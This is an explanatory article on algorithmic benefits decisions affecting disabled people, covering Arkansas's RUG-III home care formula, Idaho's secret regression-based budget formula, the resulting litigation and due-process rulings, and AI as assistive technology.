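# AI and disabled people: automated benefits decisions and assistive technology

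## Disability, public benefits and the software used in both

Government agencies use formulas and software to decide who counts as disabled, who keeps public health coverage and how many hours of paid help a person gets at home. Disabled people also use AI themselves as assistive technology, which is equipment or software that helps a disabled person do something. A blind person can point a phone at a letter and hear it read aloud, and a person whose speech strangers cannot understand can talk through a program that has learned their voice. In both fields, someone has to choose the system's goals, how to weight them and whose judgments set the weights. This choice is called value specification, and it is hard here because disabled people are a minority in most populations and differ a great deal from one another.

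The World Health Organization's *Disability* (2023) estimates that 1.3 billion people, 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability. In the United States, 10.9 million disabled people under 65 receive federal benefits through Social Security, Supplemental Security Income (a payment for people with low incomes and few assets) or both, according to the Social Security Administration's *Monthly Statistical Snapshot, July 2026* (2026). About 7 million people receive Social Security as disabled workers, at an average of $1,635 a month.

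Help at home comes mostly from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, which the states run under federal rules. Mohamed, Burns and O'Malley Watts (2026), in *Medicaid Home Care (HCBS) in 2025*, a brief for the health policy organisation KFF, estimate that 5.1 million people used Medicaid home care in 2023. Carpenter, Stepanczuk and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Users and Expenditures for Home and Community-Based Services*, count 8.4 million for the same year. The figures differ mostly because the two counts use different definitions. KFF's *How Many People Use Medicaid Long-Term Services and Supports* (2023) explains a similar gap in older data: the government counted anyone with a single claim and included services such as case management, while KFF tried to count only people with ongoing care. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of how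 many people depend on a paid helper week after week.

### What counts as disabled

An agency can define disability by diagnosis, by function or by ability to work, and the same person can qualify under one definition but not another.

To count as disabled under the Social Security Administration (2024) instructions, an applicant must have a medically determinable impairment that will probably end in death or last at least twelve months. It must also be severe enough that the applicant can do neither their old job nor any other substantial paid work in the national economy, given their age, education and experience. Examiners follow a fixed sequence of questions and stop at the first one that settles the claim. According to the legal-information site DisabilitySecrets, they ask whether the applicant is doing substantial work now, how severe the condition is, whether it meets specific medical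 criteria, and whether it rules out past work or any other job. Diagnosis matters for the medical criteria, and an applicant whose condition meets an official listing does not have to show that no job would suit them.

States generally assess the need for Medicaid home care by how well a person manages activities of daily living, such as eating and bathing. Most states also cap applicants' income at $2,901 a month (the 2025 figure) and usually limit their assets to $2,000. Diagnosis matters too, because states reserve many of their more than 300 home care programmes for particular groups, such as people with intellectual or developmental disabilities. A wheelchair user with a full-time desk job may fail Social Security's test despite needing help getting out of bed every morning, while someone with severe depression may pass it without needing help with bathing.

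A disagreement about what causes disability underlies the tests. On the medical model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* describes it, a person's limitations result mainly from the state of their own body or mind, while on the social model they result from the way society excludes people with impairments, through prejudice or through buildings and routines that suit other bodies. The British group Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS) gave the social model its best-known form in UPIAS and the Disability Alliance's *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976): "it is society which disables physically impaired people". That statement covers only physical impairments, and critics argue that strong versions of the social model understate the disadvantage caused by impairment itself. The World Health Organization takes a position between the two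 models, treating disability as an interaction between a health condition and a person's surroundings.

The difference matters for software because a questionnaire has to be based on one view or another. If an assessor asks whether a person can bathe alone but never whether the bathroom has a step, the answers will make the difficulty seem to come entirely from the person's body.

*Fundamental Principles* also reports a 1975 meeting between UPIAS and the Disability Alliance, an umbrella body that campaigned for a disability income. Anyone who writes a formula for care is likely to face the dispute they had there. The Alliance had published figures for how much people with particular kinds of disability should receive. The UPIAS speakers objected that some thirty experts had worked on the figures before the Alliance had involved disabled people. Peter Townsend, for the Alliance, said that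 members could change the figures democratically, and that the experts had been there to lend dignity to a correspondence with the Prime Minister. Both organisations had agreed beforehand that disabled people should control their own lives, with the advice and help of others, but they could not agree on how this principle applied to setting payments.

### From application to appeal

When a woman with multiple sclerosis applies for Medicaid home care, the details differ between states, but the order of events is much the same.

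An applicant first reports her income, savings and disability. The state's eligibility software may check her answers against other official records and may open, renew or close her coverage based on the result. A mistake at this point can leave her without coverage before anyone has asked what help she needs.

The next step is the needs assessment, a structured interview or questionnaire. A nurse or other assessor asks how much help she needs with dressing, bathing, eating and moving about, and often enters the answers on a laptop. Those answers require a good deal of judgment. Her condition may be worse in the evening than during the assessor's morning visit, and somebody has to decide whether to record that she needs "some help" or "a lot of help". The software then converts the answers into scores, by adding up points or by grouping her with people who have similar answers.

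An allocation formula turns the scores into home care hours or a sum of money. Whoever wrote the formula decided in advance how much weight to give trouble with eating compared with trouble with bathing, and the same weights apply to every applicant.

The state then sends her a notice, which software may also generate from a template. If the notice gives only the new number of hours, she cannot tell whether the assessor ticked the wrong box, a programmer made an error or the state changed the formula, and each calls for a different complaint.

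If she appeals, the outcome depends largely on whether the official hearing her case has an override, the power to replace the system's result with a different one. With an override, the official can consider what her mornings and evenings are actually like and grant more hours. Otherwise, the official can only correct wrong answers and run the formula again, so the appeal fails if every answer was already right, even if the hours are too few.

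### Four kinds of system

People call all sorts of things "the algorithm" in disputes over benefits, and the differences matter for working out what went wrong.

In some systems, officials or contractors write fixed rules in advance that set the result for each combination of answers, and a computer applies them. Arkansas set home care hours this way, with a formula that sorted people into classes. A person who had the rules could work out the result by hand.

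A statistical formula gets its weights from past data. In a common version, linear regression, the predicted cost of a person's care is

cost = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Idaho used a formula fitted to past data to set care budgets. The inputs to such a formula are facts from a person's assessment, such as a score for help with eating. An analyst's program finds a constant and a weight for each fact that bring the predictions as close as possible, over all the people in the data, to what their care actually cost. Nobody decides directly that help with eating is worth a certain sum. The program calculates that sum from the records, so any errors in the records affect it.

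A predictive risk score estimates how likely an event is. A benefits agency might score every claim for the chance of an overpayment and send the highest-scoring claims to its investigators. Someone has to choose the cut-off score above which claims are investigated. A lower cut-off catches more overpayments but also puts more honest claimants under investigation, and data can't determine how many honest claimants it is acceptable to investigate for each overpayment caught.

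Language and vision models learn from very large collections of text, speech or images and produce new text or speech in response to what a user gives them. An app that describes photographs aloud to a blind person uses such a model. Nobody wrote a rule for each photograph, so a wrong description usually can't be fixed by correcting a single line of code.

Several well-known benefits cases, including Arkansas's, involve simple formulas and no machine learning. They are still relevant to AI because the people who build a language model also have to choose what to measure, what to reward and what happens when a user disagrees with the output. The cases show that such choices can cause serious problems even when the software is simple. An outsider with access to a short formula can find the line that cut someone's hours of care, but the equivalent choices in a large model are spread across training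 data, ratings and instructions, where they are much harder to find.

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The standard example in home care is using past spending to represent need, because states have records of what they paid but no database records need directly. Spending understates need in predictable cases. KFF notes that shortages of care workers often leave people with fewer hours or fewer kinds of care than they need. A man whose agency could not find anyone to cover his evenings will have low recorded spending for that year, and so will a woman whose daughter gave up a job to look after her. A formula fitted to those records will give low budgets to people like them.

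### Wrongful denial, wrongful award and *Goldberg v. Kelly*

A system that decides on benefits can make two kinds of error. In a wrongful denial, the agency refuses, reduces or ends benefits for someone who is entitled to them. In a wrongful award, it pays someone who is not eligible or pays more than the rules allow. A combined error rate hides most of the important information, because the two errors harm different people in different ways.

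A wrongful award costs public money, and in a programme with a fixed number of places it can also take a place from another disabled person. Burns, Wolk and O'Malley Watts (2025) report in *A Look at Waiting Lists for Medicaid Home- and Community-Based Services* that about half of the people who use Medicaid home care get it through waivers, and that states may limit how many people a waiver serves. In a 2022 survey that KFF cites, states had 656,000 people on their waiting lists, with an average wait of 45 months.

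When someone who cannot get out of bed, eat or use the toilet alone is wrongly denied help, the harm starts on the first day without a helper. Winning an appeal three months later does not undo that harm, because a state can pay back withheld cash but cannot provide missed meals and baths retroactively.

American law drew a similar distinction long before states used software in this way. Due process is the US constitutional right to notice with reasons and a fair hearing before the state takes away a benefit. The leading welfare case is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). In that case, New York City sent recipients a letter giving its reasons at least seven days before it stopped their aid, and they could ask in writing for a review by a higher official. They could get a full hearing only after the aid stopped, and those who won received back payment.

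The U.S. Supreme Court held that before a state ends welfare payments, it must give the recipient timely notice detailing the reasons and offer a hearing. At the hearing, the recipient must be allowed to speak in person, confront adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person who decides must be impartial, rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons for the decision. The Court did not require a full trial or a lawyer at public expense.

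The majority accepted that hearings cost money, and that the state would pay some ineligible people before their hearings and probably never recover the money. But it also considered the eligible person who loses "the very means by which to live while he waits". It found that this person's interest, together with the state's own interest in getting the decision right, clearly outweighed the expense.

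In *Goldberg*, the Court also wanted recipients to be able to challenge both false facts and the misapplication of rules to their case, which is difficult if the rules are in a program they aren't allowed to see. It said the chance to be heard must be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". The case concerned cash welfare, but federal regulations hold state Medicaid hearings to the same standard, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) separately bars disability discrimination by state and local government.

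### Why agencies and disabled people want these tools

One good reason for agencies to want a standard tool is consistency. Two assessors can visit the same woman in the same week and reach very different views of how much help she needs. If each simply names a number of hours, her care depends on which assessor she gets. With a standard questionnaire and formula, assessors still use their judgment, but only to answer particular questions, and two people with the same answers get the same hours.

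Speed also matters, most of all to the applicants waiting for decisions. Social Security's backlog of initial disability claims peaked at nearly 1.3 million in the 2024 fiscal year and was 884,000 in July 2026, according to figures in the Cibola Citizen, a local newspaper.

The federal budget law of 2025 will reduce federal Medicaid spending by an estimated $911 billion over ten years, about 14%, according to KFF's *States' Management of Medicaid Home Care Spending Ahead of H.R. 1 Effects*. After the last major federal reduction, every state cut its home care spending; 40 served fewer people, and 47 cut benefits or payment rates. In KFF's survey, 37 states cap spending per person in at least one waiver, and 34 limit the quantity of personal care. A legislature is entitled to set a budget, and a formula lets it share out a limited sum by a known method. But a formula can also disguise a cut,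 because an official can lower thousands of people's care hours at once by changing one number, and each person gets a letter that looks like a finding about their own needs.

What disabled people want from AI has more to do with control over their own lives, the principle UPIAS put to the Alliance. A blind man who asks a neighbour to read him a letter from his bank has to wait until the neighbour is free, and the neighbour learns what is in his account. With an app on his phone, he can read it himself at any hour. A woman who spells out her sentences letter by letter on a speech device loses her turn in most conversations, so software that guesses the rest of the sentence can be worth having even if it sometimes guesses wrong. When a tool fails, these users can also stop using it or check it against another one, but an applicant for home care has no such choice about the state's formula.

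## Arkansas: home care hours set by a classification formula

Until 2016 a nurse decided how much paid help a disabled person in Arkansas got at home. *ARChoices*, a 2017 guide from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that took the state to court, describes how a state nurse visited, asked about 30 questions and settled on a number of hours. People aged 65 and over could get up to about 48 hours a week, and younger disabled people, who were in a separate Medicaid programme, could get up to 56. In 2013 the state introduced ArPath, a needs assessment with more than 280 questions, but nurses still chose the hours.

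In January 2016 the state merged the two programmes into ARChoices and took that choice away. Nurses still asked the ArPath questions, but software then used some of the answers to sort each person into one of 23 Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), each with a fixed number of home care hours. Nurses could not override the result, just as assessors in Australia now cannot override care budgets.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services, which runs ARChoices, says federal officials approved the programme on the understanding that it would start using an objective tool to allocate hours. The state also described the nurses' system as vulnerable to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. People in the programme replied that nobody had shown evidence of such bias in Arkansas.

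### How the method sorts people

The Arkansas algorithm ran to 16 pages, but the published description of the home care version is easier to follow. *A RUG-III Case-Mix System for Home Care* (Bjorkgren, Fries and Shugarman, 2000) took a classification that many American nursing homes already used for payment and fitted it to 804 people seeking home care in Michigan. Brant Fries, a professor of public health at the University of Michigan, had helped invent the original classification and later testified in the Arkansas litigation.

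The method starts with seven categories in a fixed order. A program checks whether a person meets the conditions for the top category, moves down if they don't, and stops at the first match.

| Category, in order of checking | Examples of what puts a person there |
|---|---|
| Special Rehabilitation | At least 120 minutes a week of physical, occupational or speech therapy |
| Extensive Services | A ventilator, a tracheostomy, feeding through a vein |
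| Special Care | Multiple sclerosis, quadriplegia, severe pressure sores, tube feeding |
| Clinically Complex | Cerebral palsy, paralysis on one side, pneumonia, urinary tract infection |
| Impaired Cognition | Poor short-term memory or decision-making |
| Behaviour Problems | Wandering, hallucinations, verbal or physical abuse |
| Reduced Physical Functions | Everyone else |

The next step is a score that adds up how much help the person needs with four daily activities: using the toilet, eating, moving in bed, and getting in and out of a bed or chair. The score ranges from 4, for the most independent people, to 15. It divides every category except Extensive Services into bands, which for Reduced Physical Functions are 4–5, 6–8, 9–10 and 11–15. It also limits who can enter some categories. A person needs at least 7 points for Extensive Services or Special Care, and can have no more than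 10 for Impaired Cognition or Behaviour Problems.

The program divides people with low scores in most of the categories further, by how many of three household tasks (preparing meals, managing medicines and using the phone) they get full help with or other people do entirely for them. The Michigan sample was sorted into 21 groups. *Resource Utilization Groups in transitional home care* (Bolster-Foucault and Holyoke, 2023) describes the full scheme as having 23 groups, the same number Arkansas used.

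Bjorkgren and colleagues then compared the care each group received with the average for the whole sample. In the Reduced Physical Functions category, people who scored 9 or 10 received 1.41 times the average, and those who scored 11 or more received 2.04 times.

Suppose a state sets hours in proportion to these figures and gives the 9–10 group 25 hours a week. If an assessor decides that a woman with a score of 10 needs slightly more help getting from bed to chair, that one answer could raise her score to 11 and her weekly hours to 36. In Arkansas, nurses scored each activity from 0 to 6 and had to choose, for instance, between 3 for "limited assistance" and 4 for "extensive assistance". Legal Aid's lawyers found that for some people, the difference between a 3 and a 4 on any of a handful of questions changed their care by dozens of hours a month.

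The fixed order of the categories can also move a person who gets sicker into a group with a lower average. A person with a score of 10 and none of the listed conditions belongs to a group that received 1.41 times the average in Michigan. If she catches pneumonia, she moves up to Clinically Complex, where people with scores of 6 to 10 received only 1.17 times the average. The two groups had only 19 and 31 members, so these averages are unreliable, and Arkansas chose its own hours for each group. But Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the cases, has said that people in Arkansas could lose hours by getting sicker in this way. Fries denies this and says the algorithm allows for such changes.

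### The error left for one person

In Michigan, the groups explained 33.7% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in the care people received. The other two thirds or so was variance among people whom the method treats as alike. In a much larger Ontario test, which covered 29,921 episodes of care, the groups explained 37.3% (*Validation of Resource Utilization Groups version III for Home Care (RUG-III/HC)*, 2008).

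A third sounds respectable for a forecast about human beings, and it is. It still leaves a large error in any one person's hours. As an illustration, suppose that need varies between people with a standard deviation of 12 hours a week, and that the groups explain a third of the variance:

total variance = 12² = 144

variance left inside the groups = 144 × ⅔ = 96

typical error for one person = √96 ≈ 9.8 hours a week

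If the state ignored the assessment and gave everyone the average number of hours, the typical error would be 12 hours a week. Assessing and classifying people reduces it to about 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one person in six needs roughly 10 hours a week more than their group's figure, which leaves them without a helper for most of a waking day each week.

This matters much less for the method's original purpose. In a nursing home with 100 residents, some need more care than their group's average and some need less. If these errors are independent, they largely cancel, leaving an average error of only about one hour per resident. The home can also move staff to the residents who need more care, but a person living alone can't use the extra hours the formula has given someone else.

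The figures above also count unpaid care. In Michigan, people received about 30 hours of help a week from family, friends and neighbours, and about 4 from paid workers. For paid care alone, the groups explained 26.3% of the variance. That fell to 7.0% when Bjorkgren and colleagues left out the rehabilitation groups, because people are placed in those groups if they already receive therapy. In Ontario, the figure for paid care alone was 20.5%.

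Bjorkgren and colleagues concluded that a measure of home care should include unpaid help, and they valued an hour of it at half an hour of a home health aide's time. They called the question of whether to treat a relative's help as a substitute for paid help "more a political than a scientific issue". If the state had based its hours on paid care alone, the one-point difference between 10 and 11 would have taken the woman from 25 hours to 29 instead of 36.

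All these studies use care received as a proxy for need. People who lived alone in the Michigan sample received about 35% less care than others, but they probably didn't need 35% less. Some of the unexplained variation therefore reflects whether people have family nearby to help, and the true error in meeting need could be smaller or larger than the illustration suggests. The studies also don't show that nurses did any better. To find out, someone would have to send several nurses to the same people and compare the hours they chose.

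### Who lost hours

The department set the hours for each group, and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers. The theoretical maximum was 81 hours a week. *Judge*, Davis's 2018 report for the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, gives Legal Aid's figures for November 2016: one person had qualified for 81 hours, 158 people had qualified for 46, and everyone else assessed had qualified for 37 or fewer.

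A review by the department in May 2016 found that 47% of people in the programme had lost hours, 43% had gained hours and 10% had stayed the same. The gains are the best evidence for the state's side, since nurses may have been assigning some of these people too few hours for years. But the department released no figures on the size of the gains and losses, so nobody outside it could tell whether the change moved hours towards people who needed them more or simply cut the total.

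The people with the greatest needs probably lost the most. By 2017, around 100 people had come to Legal Aid. Most had been getting 40 hours or more a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. People who call a lawyer aren't a representative sample, but the limits on hours also suggest that those with the greatest needs lost the most. Anyone who had 56 hours and didn't qualify for one of the few groups allowed more than 37 lost at least 19 hours a week, a third of their care.

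Ethel Jacobs was 90, had advanced dementia, could not leave her bed and had a feeding tube. Aides washed, dressed and fed her while her son was at work. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* reports that the new system cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. Hope K's blog article *The People vs Artificial Intelligence* reports that Bradley Ledgerwood, an alderman in the small town of Cash who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours to 32.

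Ledgerwood and six others later sued in state court. They had been receiving 40 to 56 hours of care and lost 43% of those hours on average, though their conditions had not improved. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017) describes people sitting in their own waste, going without meals and risking falls.

People who asked why their hours had fallen could not get an answer, because the officials didn't know either. The director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

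### The mistakes in the software

Jacobs's case went to trial in federal court in October 2016. Fries testified about how the method worked. When he classified Jacobs using her assessment, he found that the state's software had put her in a less severe group than the method required.

More mistakes came out during the litigation. The Markup (2020) reports that the company that installed the state's system had not properly accounted for diabetes or cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. In the published method, a diagnosis of cerebral palsy is enough to put someone in Clinically Complex. If a program fails to account for the diagnosis, the same person can be placed as low as Reduced Physical Functions. For people with scores of 11 or more, the Michigan averages for those two categories were 2.60 and 2.04, so the person would lose about a fifth of their hours in a state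 that followed those averages.

It is less clear whether the diabetes problem was an error. The company had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes, though nobody had knowingly chosen that version for the people affected. Fries reported to the state that the omission had reduced hours for about 19% of everyone in the programme. He didn't call it an error, because New York used the same version and he thought the choice between the two was marginal.

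Ordinary appeals had little chance of finding any of this. De Liban says that of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, mostly Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural points. A hearing officer would need the rules, and someone who could work through them by hand, to discover that the software was running the wrong version. In Jacobs's case, that person was the method's inventor, who did so at trial. Legal Aid asked for $151,560 in legal fees for the trial. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that the judge awarded half, partly because Jacobs had not won every claim.

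### Two rulings about notice

In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D. P. Marshall of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found for Jacobs on her claim about notice. He ordered the department to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for changing them. He found against her on "ascertainable standards", the claim that the state lacked rules that people could learn and hold it to. He dismissed her complaints about the hearing process but allowed her to bring them again. The order covered only Jacobs, but the department promised in court to improve its notices for everyone.

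Arkansas could therefore keep its formula as long as it explained the results. An explanation helps someone prepare an appeal, and it is more than Idaho had offered, since that state had refused to disclose its formula at all. But explaining the result doesn't give a person more hours if the formula still produces 35.

The seven people who sued in state court in January 2017 challenged how the department had made the rule. Arkansas law requires an agency to announce a proposed rule and let the public comment on it. The plaintiffs said the department's 2015 notice had not made clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. In February, Judge Wendell Griffen of Pulaski County temporarily stopped the department from reassessing the seven and cutting their hours.

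The state supreme court unanimously upheld his order in November 2017. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the justices agreed that the plaintiffs would probably win and faced irreparable harm (harm that later payment could not undo). They also held that the seven did not have to go through the department's own appeals before suing.

### The ban, the emergency rule and the backlog

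On 14 May 2018 Griffen went further and barred the department from using RUGs for anyone in Arkansas until it had properly adopted a rule. Three days later the department submitted an emergency rule using the same method to a legislative committee, which approved it. State law allows an emergency rule without public notice when there is "imminent peril" to health, safety or welfare, or when federal law requires quick action. Griffen suspended the rule within days, called it a "manufactured emergency" and held the department in contempt.

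The Arkansas Supreme Court overturned Griffen's contempt finding in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Five of the seven justices reasoned that he had banned the method only until the department "properly promulgated" it, and that an emergency rule was a lawful way to do so. The two dissenters noted that the official who had signed the emergency justification testified that she knew of no facts showing imminent peril, and that another official knew of no request to the federal government to use a different method.

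The department did ask the federal agency that oversees Medicaid afterwards, and the agency's answer supported the department's position. In June 2018 George Failla, a senior official there, wrote that the state had to use the assessment method named in its agreement for ARChoices. The agency had approved no alternative and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The federal government paid about 70% of the programme's costs, so the state had reason to comply. De Liban replied that the department's letter to Failla was short and slanted, that federal regulations did not require an algorithm, and that nurses had used ArPath together with their own judgment until 2016.

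The state was probably right that, having agreed to use a particular tool, it could not simply hand the decision back to its nurses. Letting nurses adjust a formula's results within limits is different, though, and Fries says he recommends this, along with introducing cuts gradually or sparing people already in a programme. He has said that Arkansas officials ignored his advice. The state was also partly responsible for the emergency, because the department could have started the process for a permanent rule at any time in the fifteen months after Griffen's first order. That process required at least 30 days' notice and a chance for the public to comment.

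The delay hurt people who had no part in the lawsuit. The department said that without RUGs it had no approved way to award hours, so it stopped processing new applications. By 11 June it had 870 applications waiting and 1,360 existing recipients due for their yearly assessment. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette later reported that by October there were almost 2,400 applications waiting and more than 2,800 assessments overdue. ARChoices accepts only people disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. The ban on the formula protected someone already receiving 50 hours a week, but it left someone who had just had a stroke and applied that summer with no hours from the programme.

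The department eventually held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October 2018. The courts had objected to how the state adopted the formula, so the state was free to use it again once it had followed the procedure. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of the Legal Aid lawyers, says that a court threw the algorithm out, which is true only of the period of the ban. The same account credits the legislature with ending RUGs for good. In December a legislative committee approved rules for a different method, which took effect in January 2019.

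### The 2019 system and the settlement

Under the replacement, a nurse from Optum, a private company, visits the person and asks the questions in a new tool, the Arkansas Independent Assessment. An algorithm uses the answers to put the person in a tier, which determines whether they are eligible. The department then draws up a service plan with hours for each eligible person.

The second part of *Medicaid Home-Based Care* says that the new system found 30% of the people in the programme ineligible. That figure comes from the plaintiffs' side, but about 30 people had also reported to Legal Aid by April 2019 that they had lost their places. The new assessment had rated some of these people's needs as not extensive enough and others' as too extensive. RUGs had usually left people with fewer hours, whereas a mistake about eligibility under the new system could take a person from 30 hours a week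 to none.

Ginger Elder says this happened to her. *Elder v. Putnam* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021) sets out the allegations in her lawsuit. The department raised her hours in 2016, 2017 and 2018, to about 30 a week. After an assessment in January 2019, it found her ineligible. She appealed at once and asked to keep her care in the meantime, as the rules allowed. The department ended it anyway on 25 March, and she had no help from the programme for two months. The department later withdrew its decision and again approved about 30 hours. Jacqueline Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor, who joined the suit, had remained eligible but lost hours while their appeals were pending. Taylor's hours fell from 137 a month to under 87.

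According to the complaint, these losses happened because the department's computers were programmed to cut or end services no later than the tenth day after a notice went out. Preventing that took at least three working days, because staff in several divisions had to enter information by hand and tell the care agency. People had ten days to appeal if they wanted to keep their care, so someone who appealed on the ninth day could lose it even if staff acted promptly. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements* (2023) says the firm had warned the department of the problem at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019.

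Lawsuits over Medicaid cuts rarely end in compensation. States are generally immune from claims for money, and a doctrine called qualified immunity usually protects individual officials. Elder, Dearmore and Taylor sued the officials personally, and in December 2022 a federal appeals court let the case continue. The state settled the following summer for $460,000. Each plaintiff received $120,000, and the rest went towards Legal Aid's fees and costs.

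Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* lists the changes that accompanied the payment. Benefits now continue automatically when people appeal on time, unless they opt out, and people have 35 days to appeal instead of 30. The department also agreed to rewrite its notices, report how many timely appeals it receives, and meet with Legal Aid at least every three months.

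The settlement binds only Arkansas. A Nebraska man with developmental disabilities has since sued the state over another assessment algorithm, which his lawyers say cuts home care for many people like him (National Health Law Program, *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*).

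## Idaho: a budget formula kept secret

Idaho used a formula to cut disabled people's care in 2011, five years before Arkansas did, and at first officials refused to tell anyone how the formula worked. The programme served about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities, including people with Down's syndrome, autism and severe epilepsy. They all qualified for care in an institution but lived in their own homes or elsewhere in the community. Each person had to plan their services within a yearly dollar budget set by the formula, whereas Arkansas's software set weekly hours.

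### How the software calculated a budget

An assessor working for a state contractor visited the person, usually with a guardian or relative present, read the medical records and filled in a six-page form. For using the toilet, for example, the assessor could choose "independent", "supervision", "assistance" or "total support". The assessor then entered the answers into software that assigned a dollar amount to some of them.

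*Memorandum Decision and Order* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2012) sets out part of the calculation for a plaintiff known as K.C. The software started from a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which gave $30,167.94. It then made other additions and subtractions, and the assessor didn't need to know any of the amounts.

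State analysts had produced the weights by fitting a regression to records of what Medicaid had paid for people in the programme. In July 2011 the state changed the weights, the variables and the constant, according to a summary of the case by the legal research site Midpage. In the invented example below, a woman gives the same answers two years in a row, but the state changes the formula in between.

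| | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $22,000 | $18,000 |
| Help with using the toilet, level 2 | 2 × $4,000 = $8,000 | 2 × $3,500 = $7,000 |
| Help with eating, level 2 | 2 × $3,000 = $6,000 | 2 × $2,500 = $5,000 |
| Needs nursing | $6,000 | No longer counted |
| Lives in a staffed home (she doesn't) | Not counted | $0 |
| Budget | $42,000 | $30,000 |

She loses $12,000, or 29%, and half of that comes from dropping a single variable from the formula. Her answers are the same as last year's, so comparing them would not explain the cut.

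Past spending is an especially poor measure of need in a programme that caps each person's spending. If a man needs $60,000 of care but has a budget of $45,000, his recorded spending will be $45,000 at most. If his neighbour spends less than her budget, her recorded spending will be the lower sum. A state that keeps refitting its formula to such records will tend to push budgets down, unless somebody corrects the ones that are too low. Idaho had a process for this, called reconsideration, in which staff reviewed the software's figure. The state abolished it in the same month it changed the formula.

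The software also compared each new budget with the previous year's. If they differed by more than 25%, it replaced the calculated figure with a higher or lower one. The department explained the rule with an example in which the formula produces $40,800, with a lower figure of $24,000 and an upper figure of $57,600:

| Last year's budget | Change to $40,800 | Budget assigned |
|---|---|---|
| $62,000 | −34% | $57,600 |
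| $52,000 | −22% | $40,800 |
| $32,000 | +28% | $24,000 |

The person in the last row received $32,000 last year. The formula now puts their needs at $40,800, but they get $24,000. If they had received $33,000 last year, the difference would have been under 25% and they would have got the full $40,800.

### The cuts and the trade secret

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho helped bring the lawsuit *K.W. v. Armstrong* in 2012. Its *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2014) describes budget cuts of as much as 42%, the total for T.M., a 23-year-old man with autism. The new calculation cut his budget by 24%, from $45,685 to $34,498. The department then refused to pay for any of his community activities, which reduced his budget to $26,211. Another plaintiff, Matthew S., lost 35% through the calculation alone. N.R., a woman with profound intellectual disability, lost 23%,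 although the assessor had recorded no change in her needs.

K.W. was 30, had severe epilepsy and needed someone with him 24 hours a day. The year before, a hearing officer had restored his budget to $102,380, reasoning that the alternative was an institution, which would cost the state more. The software then calculated his next budget at $72,149.

The letters announcing these cuts gave no reasons. According to the complaint, people who appealed could learn what the assessor had entered and the resulting budget, but the department called the formulas used to calculate it a "trade secret". Trade secrecy normally protects a business from its competitors, and Idaho seems to have had none in setting its own Medicaid budgets. The plaintiffs also pointed to a federal Medicaid provision that requires states to make their method for setting individual budgets open to public inspection.

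### The fight over the notices

Judge B. Lynn Winmill halted the cuts for the first plaintiffs and then had to decide what a lawful notice had to include. The state proposed to attach each person's answers and the calculation spreadsheet, so that people could compare them with the previous year's and work out why their budgets had been cut. In 2012 Winmill compared the spreadsheets of K.S., a man with Down's syndrome, and could not find out why K.S.'s budget had fallen by $8,668.41.

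The state objected that explaining each change would take two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and perhaps a new database costing millions. A former assessor, Laurel Larsen, replied that assessors already knew which answers had changed and could explain them in half an hour or less. Winmill agreed, but said officials would also have to describe any changes to the system itself, which assessors knew nothing about.

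In March 2014, in a further *Memorandum Decision and Order*, Winmill extended the protection to everyone in the programme. The state had drafted a second notice listing four things that might have changed a budget, including the person's answers and the budget tool, but recipients could not tell which combination had changed theirs. The state argued that people had a right to services but not to any particular budget, and that restoring everyone's budget would cost $16.4 million. Winmill answered that the budget limits the services a person can buy, so cutting the budget also cuts their services.

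The state appealed, arguing that merely calculating a lower budget did not trigger the right to a hearing, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in June 2015 and kept the injunction in place. People therefore had a right to reasons as soon as the software produced a lower figure, even if no official had yet refused a particular service. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* puts the value of the restored care at about $30 million a year.

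### What the court found inside the formula

Once the plaintiffs' lawyers had the formula and the data behind it, they could challenge the calculation itself. Winmill ruled on that challenge in March 2016, in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016).

The state had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in the department's systems, and others had missing or unbelievable entries, including one person's budget of $24 million. Analysts loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733, about a fifth of the original number. Winmill put the share of unused records at 66%, which fits only if the first 1,300 are excluded from the count.

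The state replied that 733 records were still a statistically significant sample. That may be true, but a large sample only reduces random error and doesn't help if the missing people differ from the rest. The state's own analyst, Derrick Snow, found a substantial shortage of people from the region around Caldwell, which he attributed to a change in record-keeping there. Winmill concluded more broadly that so many known errors suggested there were also unknown ones and that quality control was poor.

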